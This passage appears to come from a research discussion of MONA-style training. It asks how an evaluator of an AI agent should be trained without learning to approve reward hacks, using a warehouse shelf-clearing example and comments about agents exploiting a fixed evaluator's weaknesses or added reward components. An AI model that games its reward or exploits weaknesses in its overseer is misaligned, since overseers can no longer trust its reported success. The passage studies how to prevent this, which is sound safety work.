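That reply addresses an evaluator that accepts everything, but a more selective one can also be dangerous. It can learn that a certain kind of idea earns reward without learning why, which puts it in Filan's middle zone. In the warehouse, it would learn that clearing those shelves tends to be followed by low recorded losses, and would then approve of clearing them.

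The reader suggested training the evaluator only a little. Another commenter replied that this would be safer than training it a lot, "but not a lot safer", and wanted a better theoretical reason to trust it. Light training would leave the evaluator with some of its original values and some interest in long-term reward, with no guarantee about which would matter more. The commenter was still willing to try it if MONA performed poorly with an untrained evaluator.

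Leaving an evaluator fixed is also risky, because an agent can learn the evaluator's weaknesses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes Cooper, a method that trains the agent and its reward model together to address this. But according to the same survey, each component a designer adds to a reward gives the agent something new to exploit.

The evaluator's training data matters most. If it is trained on whether actions earned reward, it will more readily approve anything that earns reward, including hacks. Training it on cases that people have investigated, with an explanation of why each action succeeded, could improve its judgement without teaching it to approve actions whose success nobody has explained. This would be much slower, and people would never explain some of the agent's best ideas.
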